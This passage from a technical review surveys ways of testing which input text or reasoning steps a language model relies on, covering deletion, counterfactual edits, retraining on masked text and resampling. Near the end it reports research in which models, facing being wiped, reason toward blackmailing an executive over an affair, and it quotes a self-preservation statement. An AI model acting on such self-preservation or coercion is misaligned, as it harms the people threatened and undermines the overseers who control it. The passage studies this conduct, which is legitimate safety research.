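To check whether the edited texts were off-distribution, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how improbable 200 original texts were under the tested model. They set a threshold that only the most improbable 1% exceeded, then counted how many altered texts exceeded it. They did this for two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned (trained further) on the task and one off-the-shelf and trained to follow instructions. The ranges below cover three attribution methods on short film reviews.

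| How the top-ranked tokens were replaced | Off-distribution, fine-tuned | Off-distribution, off-the-shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by one of the three editors | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Hidden by attention masking | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Replaced by placeholder tokens | 0–1.8% | 93.3–99.8% |

Hase and colleagues found attention masking and mask tokens the least harmful methods for BERT and RoBERTa. For off-the-shelf Gemma, which did not learn by filling in masks, both were usually worse than deletion. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the low figures for the fine-tuned version to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to style, so these figures do not show that the altered texts were natural. The check also can't detect a change in meaning when the text remains fluent, as in the passage where "he" comes to mean John.

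With the smallest editor and the fine-tuned model, changing the label of a short film review meant editing 33.5% of its tokens on average when a simple gradient method ranked them. The average was 35.5% with erasure, which removes one token at a time, and 44.6% with a random ranking. These averages count texts whose label never changed as 50%. Two more elaborate methods, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, did about as well as random ranking.

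The differences were smaller for the off-the-shelf model. Erasure was the best method on the short reviews, at 40.8% compared with 44.8% for random, and no method consistently beat random on news topics.

The result for erasure gives deletion some support. Pham and colleagues had shown that a ranking tends to do best when the test removes words the same way the ranking method did. Here the test used an editor instead, and erasure still did well. However, the evidence covers single words in classification tasks, where few references run from one sentence to another.

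For the off-the-shelf model, the three editors produced largely the same ranking of attribution methods, while deletion, masking and placeholders produced inconsistent rankings. The agreement between editors is encouraging, but all three had the same kind of training and could share the same faults. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may change the label by exploiting a shortcut in the tested model.

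### What else changes with the edit?

Yang and colleagues object that even a one-word edit does not define a single causal question. We know exactly which tokens changed, but the edit also affects grammatical links and word statistics, and the model may respond to any of these. "The effect of gender" could therefore refer to many different hypothetical prompts.

A distinction from research on human readers makes this objection more precise. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, separate the natural effect of a feature from its isolated effect. The natural effect includes everything that tends to accompany the feature. The isolated effect compares texts with and without the feature while the rest of the text follows the same distribution in both groups:

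isolated effect = average over r of [Y(feature present, r) − Y(feature absent, r)]

Here r is the rest of the text and Y is the outcome, such as a reader's rating. Lin and colleagues use the example of humour in film scripts, which tends to come with optimism. Suppose a model gives scripts these scores:

| | Optimistic | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|
| Funny | 8 | 6 |
| Not funny | 7 | 5 |

Humour adds 1 point whatever the mood, so its isolated effect is 1 point. But if 80% of the funny scripts and 30% of the others are optimistic, their average scores are 7.6 and 5.6. The natural effect is then 2 points, half of which comes from funny scripts being optimistic more often.

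An edit is meant to measure the isolated effect for one text, but it fails if the editor also changes the mood. In one edit that Matton and colleagues checked, GPT-4o was asked to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman. It swapped the people instead, so the person fidgeting with their pockets changed from a Black man to a White woman, and the edit changed gender as well as race. Just deleting the sentence about Charlie's home fails to measure the isolated effect for the same reason.

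An experimenter can partly correct for such side effects by describing the rest of each text and comparing only texts with similar descriptions. Lin and colleagues show that a more detailed description captures more of what influences the outcome, but may also nearly reveal whether the feature is present. When it does, few funny scripts have an unfunny counterpart with a similar description, so the estimate becomes unstable.

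### A new fact in an old text

Counterfactual edits can also make a text incoherent, by introducing a contradiction rather than the gap a deletion can leave. Suppose a review reads "The waiter was rude. We complained to the manager about him." If an editor changes only "rude" to "friendly", the complaint no longer makes sense. The predicted rating may hardly rise, either because the complaint still suggests bad service or because the model reacts to the contradiction, as models did to the vegetarian's cheeseburger order.

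The editor could also change the complaint to praise, but then the score measures the effect of changing both statements. That works for a claim about service in general. For a claim about the first sentence alone, it's better to use a neutral second sentence in both versions, such as "We spoke to the manager about him."

Some concepts affect the wording throughout a text. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) discuss a news commentary on a speech by Donald Trump. They expect that a classifier could still identify him after his name was deleted, because the choice of politician also affects the topics and adjectives. Replacing his name with another politician's would therefore leave an article whose details still fit Trump.

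### Compared with what?

The effect of good food on a predicted rating has no single size, because it depends on what the original review is compared with. Abraham and colleagues measured this for a BERT model trained to rate reviews. Changing a review's description of the food from good to bad lowered the model's rating by 1.90 stars on average, while leaving the food out lowered it by 0.82.

Different alternatives can also reveal different behaviour. In the bake-sale question, removing the men's wealth showed that it had been making the GPT models cautious. Swapping their wealth showed that both models were more likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when he was the rich one. A study should therefore report the alternative as part of its result, for example "relied on the food being good rather than bad". Averaging over several alternatives makes the result less dependent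 on any one of them, but it still depends on which ones are chosen.

Some content has no obvious opposite. An experimenter can replace "rude" with "friendly", but it's unclear what should replace a paragraph of background on a company's history. Matton and colleagues had a similar problem with the medical questions. They doubted that changing a measure of heart function from 30 to 35 would mean anything, so they only removed information from those questions. Done well, such an edit deletes the information and repairs the text around it.

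### The editor's habits

A language model may also add its own stereotypes to an edit. Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite a tweet in support of feminism as if a teenage girl had written it. The result begins "OMG, like, I totally need feminism cuz". A version written as if by a farmer begins with "Gosh" and mentions being out in the fields. A classifier that reacts to these tweets may be responding to the slang rather than to the writer's age or job.

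The benchmark of such tweets by Gat and colleagues scored ChatGPT's edits against GPT-4's, treating GPT-4's as correct, so any stereotypes the two models share would raise ChatGPT's score. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have introduced biases. Human edits of a small sample would be a useful check, as would Yang and colleagues' paraphrase control, with the same editor writing both the paraphrases and the counterfactuals.

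An edit that clashes with the surrounding style can also have too little effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that in models' written reasoning, handwritten or borrowed sentences had effects near zero, while sentences the model had generated itself had much larger effects.

### Changing the representation instead of the text

Feder and colleagues considered convincing text edits too hard to generate for most concepts, so their method, CausaLM, changes the model's internal representation of the text instead. They train a second copy of a language model such as BERT to "forget" the concept under test while keeping related concepts that might be confused with it. A classifier then makes predictions from the original and altered representations, and the effect is the sum of the absolute differences between each label's average probabilities. If three labels average 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with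 the original representation and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 with the altered one, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

The text doesn't change, so no pronoun loses its referent and no new fact contradicts an old one. But the method can only remove a concept, not replace it. It also compares two models with different training, so part of the difference may come from the training rather than the missing concept.

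CausaLM was one of the six published methods that failed to beat the simple baseline on CEBaB. INLP, which removes a concept from the original model's representations without retraining it, matched the baseline at predicting the direction of effects. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a method's success may depend on staying close to the original model.

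## Does retraining the model on incomplete text solve the problem?

Retraining removes one source of distortion but leaves others. Once a model has been trained on texts with gaps, gaps are no longer unusual input, so any remaining fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. But retraining creates a different model, which may not rely on the same text as the original. It also cannot recover who "he" refers to if the text that identified him was deleted.

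### Remove and retrain

Researchers first tried retraining on incomplete data with image models. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a large collection of photographs. It labelled 76.68% of the intact test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with an average colour.

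They then trained new copies of the network from scratch on images with 90% of the pixels missing. These copies labelled 63.53% of such images correctly. The remaining pixels evidently held most of the information needed for the task, so more than four-fifths of the original fall in accuracy seems to have come from the unfamiliar look of the images.

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test of importance rankings called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

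1. Train a network, then use the method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in every image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times, because training results vary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the top 30, 50, 70 and 90%.
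5. Compare the results with those for a random ranking.

If accuracy falls faster than it does with the random ranking, the method has found informative pixels. Several popular methods, including simple gradients, did no better than the random ranking.

Hooker and colleagues tested retraining on an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last, and removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

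### Redundant words

ROAR has trouble with repeated information, which is common in text. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a ranking puts "great" first and that word is masked, a retrained classifier can still infer the sentiment from "liked", so its accuracy stays high. The original classifier may have relied on "great", but the ROAR result would look the same if the ranking were bad.

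Their solution, Recursive ROAR, computes a new ranking after each round. The experimenter masks the top 10% of words, retrains the classifier, ranks the remaining words by their importance to the new classifier, and masks the next 10%. The new classifier depends on "liked", so a faithful method should now rank that word first.

Madsen and colleagues tested four ranking methods on eight datasets. They scored each method by how much lower accuracy was than with random masking, as a percentage of the largest possible gap. No method was consistently best. On pairs of sentences, integrated gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa but −13.9% (worse than random) for an older type of network. On long health records full of repetition, simple gradients beat random masking only when the procedure was recursive.

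### How much information survives the damage?

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, applied the same principle to models that predict the next word. They asked how much a model gains from 512 extra tokens of context, and how much of that gain survives when those tokens are damaged. For each kind of damage, they trained a new model with the GPT-2 design on Wikipedia articles whose extra context had that damage. They left the text closest to the predicted words intact.

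Write L for a model's average surprisal per token on articles it has not seen. The ablated information is the share of the gain that the damage destroys:

ablated information = (L with damaged context − L with full context) / (L with no extra context − L with full context)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average surprisal is 4.20 bits without the extra context, 4.00 with it intact and 4.03 with its sentences shuffled. The ablated information is then 0.03 / 0.20, or 15%.

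| Change to the 512 extra tokens | Loss for the next 256 tokens | Loss for the 256 after those |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Words shuffled within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Whole sentences shuffled | 17% | 14% |
| Only names and quantities kept | 39% | 31% |
| Earlier text from the same article used instead | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling sentences breaks many of the links between them, yet it removed only about a sixth of the usable information. Keeping only nouns and verbs removed 13% of the usable information in the nearer tokens. For the farther tokens, keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs slightly improved the predictions, even though this deleted every pronoun and conjunction. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter context made the model less likely to memorise irrelevant details of its training text.

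They also tested a model on damaged text without first training it on such text. Removing whole classes of words considerably reduced its performance, even where the experiments with retrained models had shown that little usable information was missing. Much of the reduction therefore came from the unfamiliar form of the text.

These figures are averages over next-word predictions in Wikipedia articles, and O'Connor and Andreas warn that the same analysis might give very different results for question answering. The figures therefore don't show that pronouns hardly matter in a deletion test.

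### Information in the data, reliance in the model

Ablated information measures what a model of a certain design *could* learn to use, and ROAR measures something similar. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one whose importance scores they started with. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely still informed the original model.

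If accuracy doesn't fall after retraining, the result is harder to interpret. In the earlier collection of reviews that end with a star rating, a model might use only the stars. If an experimenter removes the stars and retrains, the new model will learn to use the words, and its accuracy may hardly change. The stars would then seem unimportant under ROAR, although the original model relied on nothing else. Recursion doesn't fix this, because the next ranking describes the new model. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular model uses, so it is "true to the data" in the terms of Chen and colleagues.

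ROAR can also overrate a ranking. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the importance maps for images without using the images or the model, so the blurring couldn't add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurring the map causes ROAR to remove solid patches, which destroys more of an image's content than removing scattered pixels. The same difference appeared when the pixels were chosen at random. Retrained networks classified bird photographs correctly 71% of the time after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% of the time after one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

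Song and colleagues also give an example in which each input consists of two coin tosses and the label is the result of the first. A map that always marks the first toss as important gets the best possible ROAR score, whichever toss the original model relied on, because a model retrained without that toss can only guess the label.

The pattern of gaps can also reveal the label. Researchers usually rank words by how strongly they support the correct label. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, "bad" is therefore masked in negative reviews but not in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. In one of their tasks, accuracy rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were missing, which lost information can't explain. They argue that such leaks can make a ranking look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

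Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings at five levels of removal with five networks each, so they trained 450 networks for each collection of images. Madsen and colleagues considered the method difficult to apply even to T5, a language model from about 2020. Full retraining is infeasible for today's largest models, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model at all.

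### One round of training for every test

Training one model on random gaps and using it for every test takes less compute than retraining for each test. The gaps don't depend on the label or on any ranking, so the model can't learn the rule about "bad".

Hase and colleagues proposed retraining on incomplete text because they worried that models respond arbitrarily to unfamiliar inputs. In their Counterfactual Training, every batch contains each text twice, once intact and once with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, with the same label for both copies. Across six datasets, this reduced accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points. On texts with missing tokens, it raised BERT's accuracy by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between deleting tokens, masking attention to them, and replacing them with mask tokens or zeros.

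The training also changed the explanation scores. Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal would most reduce the model's confidence. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the comprehensiveness of the best set they found fell from 55.8 points for ordinary models to 31.6 for models trained on text with gaps. On pairs of sentences, it fell only from 87.4 to 84.6. Hase and colleagues explain the falls by saying that words whose removal destroys a model's confidence are easier to find when the shortened text is off-distribution. They are probably right, but the two kinds of model may also rely on different words.

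In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) refined the procedure. They call it masked fine-tuning:

1. Leave half of each training batch intact.
2. For every text in the other half, draw a masking rate between 0 and 100%, then mask that share of its tokens at random.
3. Train the model to give the correct label for both halves.
4. When deciding how long to train, check the model on both an intact and a masked copy of the validation data.

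Training RoBERTa on masked text did not lower its accuracy on intact text across 16 datasets, although training took up to about twice as long. The benefit was clearest when every token was masked, because the best a model can do then is choose the most common label. Models trained on masked text did about that well, while ordinary models did worse.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the masked texts were still off-distribution for the model. They recorded its internal states on randomly masked texts, then checked whether its states were unusual when an importance ranking chose the masks. Only models trained with masked fine-tuning consistently passed. This check is useful because a model that processes random gaps normally can still behave unusually when the most important words are missing.

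Leave-one-out and a related search method gave the most faithful rankings for these models. On short film reviews, leave-one-out scored 16.6 and simple gradients scored 12.2 when both ignored whether a word counted for or against the label. Leave-one-out scored 51.6 when it took that direction into account. This is encouraging for deletion tests, but leave-one-out and the test that scored it both mask words, which is the bias Pham and colleagues described.

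*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) presents a third method, which also limits how much text the test removes. The experimenter fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fixed share of their elements missing, then never exceeds that share in the test. Suppose the limit is 10%, the text has 100 tokens and the explanation names 40 of them. Removing half of the explanation would take out 20 tokens, so the limit reduces this to 10. The experimenter draws many random sets of 10 from the 40 and averages the results. ICE leaves the model unchanged and instead compares the explanation with random ones.

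Zheng and colleagues checked their test, F-Fidelity, by adding increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, so they knew how the resulting versions should rank. A correlation of −1 meant that a test ranked them correctly, and +1 meant that it reversed the order. For one type of explanation on small photographs, F-Fidelity scored −0.60 and ROAR scored +0.99.

On film reviews and yes-or-no questions, however, fine-tuning made almost no difference, so F-Fidelity's advantage on images did not carry over to these two text datasets. Removing words and testing the original model already ranked the explanations almost perfectly, perhaps because the noise made them too easy to tell apart.

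### Correcting the output instead

Another approach leaves the model's weights alone and corrects its answers. It starts from missingness bias, which Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) describe in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* as a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by the way an experimenter removes part of the input. When they blacked out patches of a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The model seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. After ResNet-50 had trained on images with half their patches missing, the bias was much smaller.

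Jain and colleagues recommend another solution for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The experimenter drops the unwanted patches, and the model processes the rest. Jain and colleagues note that removing objects from images is harder than removing words from sentences. Words are easy to delete, but deleting them can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to, a problem that image patches don't have.

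Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a model gives each answer with intact inputs and with incomplete ones:

missingness bias = KL(answer frequencies on incomplete inputs, answer frequencies on intact inputs)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are the same. If a model answers "yes" to 50% of the intact texts and 80% of the incomplete ones, the bias is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

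Their method, MCal, corrects the model's logits, which are its raw scores for the possible answers. If z is the list of logits for an incomplete input, the corrected list is Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. MCal fits W and b so that the corrected answer to an incomplete input matches the model's answer to the intact one. With four possible answers, there are only 20 numbers to fit, and the procedure is certain to approach the best linear correction for the examples used. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of missing input, such as 10% or 20%.

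MCal was tested on medical images, tables and questions. The tests on questions used Llama-3.1-8B and replaced the missing words with a placeholder. MCal often left less bias than retraining did, without making the models less accurate. But much of this advantage probably came from using a separate correction for each share of missing input. A single correction for all shares typically did worse than retraining.

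MCal works best when gaps push most answers in the same direction, but broken references push them in different directions. One deletion may change "Charlie" to "John", and another may change "yes" to "no" in one text and "no" to "yes" in the next. If equal numbers of answers flip each way, the missingness bias is zero, even though many individual answers are wrong. The correction also uses only the logits, so it can't distinguish a missing fact from a pronoun whose meaning has changed. And it requires a short list of possible answers, whereas a chatbot chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands.

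### Gaps that leave no trace

Training on incomplete text mainly reduces the part of a leave-one-out score that comes from unnatural text, rather than the parts that come from lost information or changed meaning. A model trained this way should learn to ignore oddities such as the stray "He" in the passage about Joan.

For the passage about John and Charlie, though, the third part was zero, so there is nothing unusual to get used to. Training on shortened texts with their original answers might teach the model that a sentence could be missing and that "he" might be someone else. But the model still has no way of knowing that the missing name was Charlie. Suppose the training raises the probability of "Charlie" from 0.02 to 0.10. The leave-one-out score for the sentence about Charlie's home then falls from 3.86 to 2.25, while the repaired deletion puts the influence of the fact itself at 0.01.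 (These probabilities are invented, like the earlier ones.)

A model trained on masks instead of deletions could learn that a masked sentence may contain the antecedent, and so assign a lower probability to "he" being John. It would then treat the reference as unclear instead of wrong, but the score would still include the effect of losing the referent.

The kind of text removed during training also matters. Hase et al. and Madsen et al. removed scattered tokens, whereas a sentence-level test removes some sentences entirely and leaves most whole. To prepare a model for ContextCite, which drops whole sentences at random, it would make more sense to do the same in training.

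### Testing the model in use

Madsen and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on masked text before anyone uses it. This is a good answer to the objection that a retrained model is a different model, because the experimenter then tests the same model that makes the decisions. Every later test also takes little compute. For a company that trains its own classifier to sort insurance claims, for example, the fine-tuning costs little and seems well worth doing.

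Retraining on incomplete text is less useful for chatbots. Madsen and colleagues worked with models that had learned to fill in masks, and they note that their method does not transfer directly to models that write one token at a time. For those models, they suggest adding random masks to the training text or telling the chatbot that some of the text has been redacted. An outside auditor can do only the second, because the company controls the training.

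Even when the tested model is the one in use, a low score can be misleading, because training on incomplete text teaches a model to recover the answer from whatever remains. For example, a model trained this way on reviews with star ratings may rely only on the stars when they are present and use the words when the stars are missing. Removing the stars would then barely change its predictions, even though it relies on them in intact reviews. To find out which the model uses in an intact review, the experimenter would have to make the stars and words disagree, such as by giving one star to a review full of praise.

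## How should a step in a model's written reasoning be tested?

The best way to test a step in a model's written reasoning is usually resampling, which means going back to the point just before the step and having the model continue from there many times. Deleting the step and keeping the rest tends to work badly, because the model wrote the rest with that step in its context.

An example from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows why. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own at least one TV, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model is asked what share of the population owns at least four. It repeats the two percentages, multiplies them to get 7.2%, and chooses the option with that figure.

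If an experimenter deletes only the multiplication, the last sentence still names the option, so the model will almost certainly give the same answer. The multiplication then gets a score near zero, even if the model originally used it to reach the answer. If the experimenter also deletes the last sentence and lets the model continue, the model will probably multiply the numbers again.

Reasoning text repeats facts more systematically than documents do, because each step reuses the results of earlier ones. Unlike a document, a model that is still writing can also restore what an experimenter has deleted. Dangling references may do less harm in reasoning text than in a document, because the question stays in the prompt and often contains the missing name or number.

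### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. They changed the reasoning in four ways, each to test one reason it might not explain the model's answer.

| Change to the reasoning | What the model does next | Possibility under test |
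|---|---|---|
| Cut it off after a given sentence | Answers at once | The model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning |
| Replace one sentence with a mistaken version | Continues the reasoning, then answers | The same |
| Reword the opening sentences | Continues the reasoning, then answers | The exact wording carries hidden information |
| Replace all of it with dots | Answers at once | The extra computation helps, whatever the text says |

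In the TV example, the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model clearly used the altered sentence, because it continued from 20% and arrived at 6%. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The eight sets ranked in almost the same order when tested with inserted mistakes. The model's dependence on its reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. A set of logic questions ranked second for dependence, although reasoning raised accuracy there by only 1 point.

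Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, and dots never improved it. On two of the sets, long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because they were unlike the text the model was trained on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore replaces all of the reasoning with a single "...", citing evidence that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements.

Only inserting a mistake tests a particular sentence. It leaves a more coherent text than a deletion does, because the model writes the remaining steps to fit the altered one. But an unchanged answer is hard to interpret, because the model may not have used the sentence or may have corrected the mistake. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers.

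### Deleting one step

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) used a more direct deletion test in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They removed one sentence from the reasoning, kept the others up to a later target sentence, and had the model write the target again. If another model judged that the new version had a different meaning, they concluded that the target depended on the removed sentence. They never removed the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would have written the removed sentence again.

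One of their 15 school maths problems is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. At one point the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." It still wrote this after an earlier sentence giving the same distance was removed. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made the model begin a sentence about what it should find first instead.

Levy and colleagues asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates in 50 such cases. The participants were right 29% of the time, while guessing would have been right 25% of the time. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the popular choice was right 40% of the time. People presumably looked for the sentence relevant to the later one, but relevance was a poor guide to the effect of deleting it.

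The deletions still may not have measured reliance well. The question also gives the distance, so deleting one copy of it could have no effect. Levy and colleagues also had the model always choose its most probable next token. A slight change in the probabilities can then change one word and the rest of the sentence after it, so a small influence may cause a large change in meaning. Coherence could also have affected the result in this example, because the sentence after the deleted one begins "First, let's understand the components", which follows naturally from a promise to go step by step.

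Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tested how single reasoning steps affect the final answer. They gave hard maths problems to five models with up to 20 billion parameters, then deleted a step, paraphrased it, replaced it with filler such as "Let me think...", or replaced the model's internal states for it with an average from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changed whether the model could reach the correct answer. The researchers attribute this to redundancy in the reasoning. Models may differ, since Basu and Chakraborty found that o4-mini usually changed its answer when one sentence was missing.

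Because single deletions did so little, Nikankin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of steps that was still enough. They first took out sentences that gave away the answer and cut off everything after the point where the model could already answer. Then they removed steps one at a time and kept a removal only if the shortened reasoning passed two checks. The model had to answer correctly in at least four of five tries, and the remaining text had to be something it might plausibly have written:

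attainability = 1 − (perplexity of the kept steps − perplexity of the full reasoning) / (perplexity of a bare correct answer − perplexity of the full reasoning)

Suppose these perplexities are 4 with the kept steps, 2 with the full reasoning and 12 with no reasoning. Attainability is then 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, which just meets their threshold.

Removing steps in an order based on the model's gradients left 18–31% of the text, depending on the model and the problem set. Removing them in a random order left 22–33%, so most of the reduction did not depend on a good ranking.

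The attainability check is a sensible guard against strange text, and other deletion studies could use it, but it can't catch fluent text whose meaning has changed. The surviving steps show what the model can manage with, which may differ from what it used the first time, because a model may draw on many steps that it could do without.

### Writing on from the same point

Resampling leaves no gap, because the experimenter throws away everything after the point of interest. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use it to measure the counterfactual importance of a sentence S:

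1. Let the model continue 100 times from just before S. Each run puts some new sentence T in its place, followed by new reasoning and a new answer.
2. Let the model continue 100 times from just after S.
3. Discard the runs from step 1 in which T means much the same as S. A program converts the sentences to vectors, and a pair counts as different if its similarity is below the median for all pairs.
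4. Compare the two sets of answers:

counterfactual importance of S = KL(answers when T differs from S, answers after S)

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, it begins to convert the number to decimal, which leads to the right answer, 19. Its chance of finishing with 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13.

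As an invented example, suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of runs after sentence 13 and 20 in the rest. When it writes something different in place of that sentence, the percentages are reversed. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is then 0.2 × log(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.2) = 0.83.

Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence misses the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model has announced the conversion but hasn't done it. The same difference appeared across the 20 pieces of reasoning that Bogdan and colleagues studied, which averaged 144 sentences. Calculations seemed most important when the model was forced to answer, while resampling showed that the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt. This makes sense because a model that has decided on a calculation will usually carry it out, whichever sentence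 comes next.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much a sentence S influences a later one. They took the probability that the later sentence, or one like it, appears after S, and subtracted the probability that it appears when something different replaces S. They compared these values with those from a method closer to deletion, which blocks the model's attention to S and measures how much its predictions for later sentences change.

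The two measures correlated positively in 19 of the 20 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and captures indirect effects as well. They concede that blocking attention forces the model to process off-distribution information. A correlation this low gives little reason to substitute one method for the other.

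### Content that comes back

The model may repeat the content of a removed sentence S a few sentences later, even after the experimenter has discarded the text that followed S. *Thought Branches* measures this tendency as resilience. Whenever the content of S reappears, the experimenter resamples from that point, and resilience is the number of rounds it takes until the content stops reappearing. Counterfactual++ importance, a stricter version of counterfactual importance, uses only runs in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembles S.

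The researchers applied both measures to a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. The model reads a company's email and learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times at every sentence.

Sentences that stated a wish to survive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, with a resilience of about 1 to 4 rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan scored higher. The ordinary measure, however, gave all kinds of sentence roughly equal importance.

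A reader would naturally take the survival statements as the motive, so their low score is informative. The researchers call this a null finding and do not rule out that self-preservation influences the models without appearing in the text.

Plans score high partly because the test requires their content to stay out of the reasoning, which favors runs in which the model has already chosen something else. One plan sentence, for example, proposes an email threatening to expose Kyle's affair. A model that intends to blackmail someone will usually mention it, so reasoning that contains nothing of the kind is very unlikely to end in blackmail.

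### Sentences the model would not have written

*Thought Branches* also tested what happens when an experimenter inserts a sentence, as Lanham and colleagues did when they inserted mistakes. The inserted sentences were meant to discourage blackmail or, in a second scenario, whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from a different run of the same model. The researchers obtained the rest by resampling at the insertion point and picking sentences with the desired meaning. They then looked at the text immediately around the insertion.

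| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. These cases account for most of the difference in the blackmail scenario, where the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as sentences from the other three sources, but changed its plan only slightly more often. The difference in final decisions was much larger than the difference in plan changes. Sentences from the other three sources had near-zero effects, while some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated blackmail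 or whistleblowing altogether.

Sentences from a different run of the same model did no better than handwritten ones, so the model's familiarity with the style can't explain the result. The result seems to depend instead on whether a sentence fits the reasoning before it. A model may ignore or soon override a sentence that doesn't fit. An experimenter who used handwritten edits could then wrongly conclude that the model relies little on its own reasoning.

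Moving reasoning between prompts can still be useful for tracing the influence of something in the prompt. For 40 multiple-choice questions, the researchers added a hint favoring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", which made the model more likely to choose that answer. They selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. Then they attached its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on to the same question *without* the hint, and let the model continue 100 times from each point.

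The more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint seems to have influenced many small choices in the reasoning. Deleting the hint from the prompt but keeping the reasoning would therefore understate the hint's effect. To measure the whole effect, an experimenter has to let the model reason again from the start.

### Advantage

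Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, propose a simpler quantity, which they borrow from reinforcement learning. The advantage of a step is how much it raises the model's chance of finishing with a particular answer:

advantage = P(answer, continuing after the step) − P(answer, continuing from just before the step)

The answer can be the correct one or the one the model originally gave. For questions about reliance, the original answer is better because the aim is to explain what the model did.

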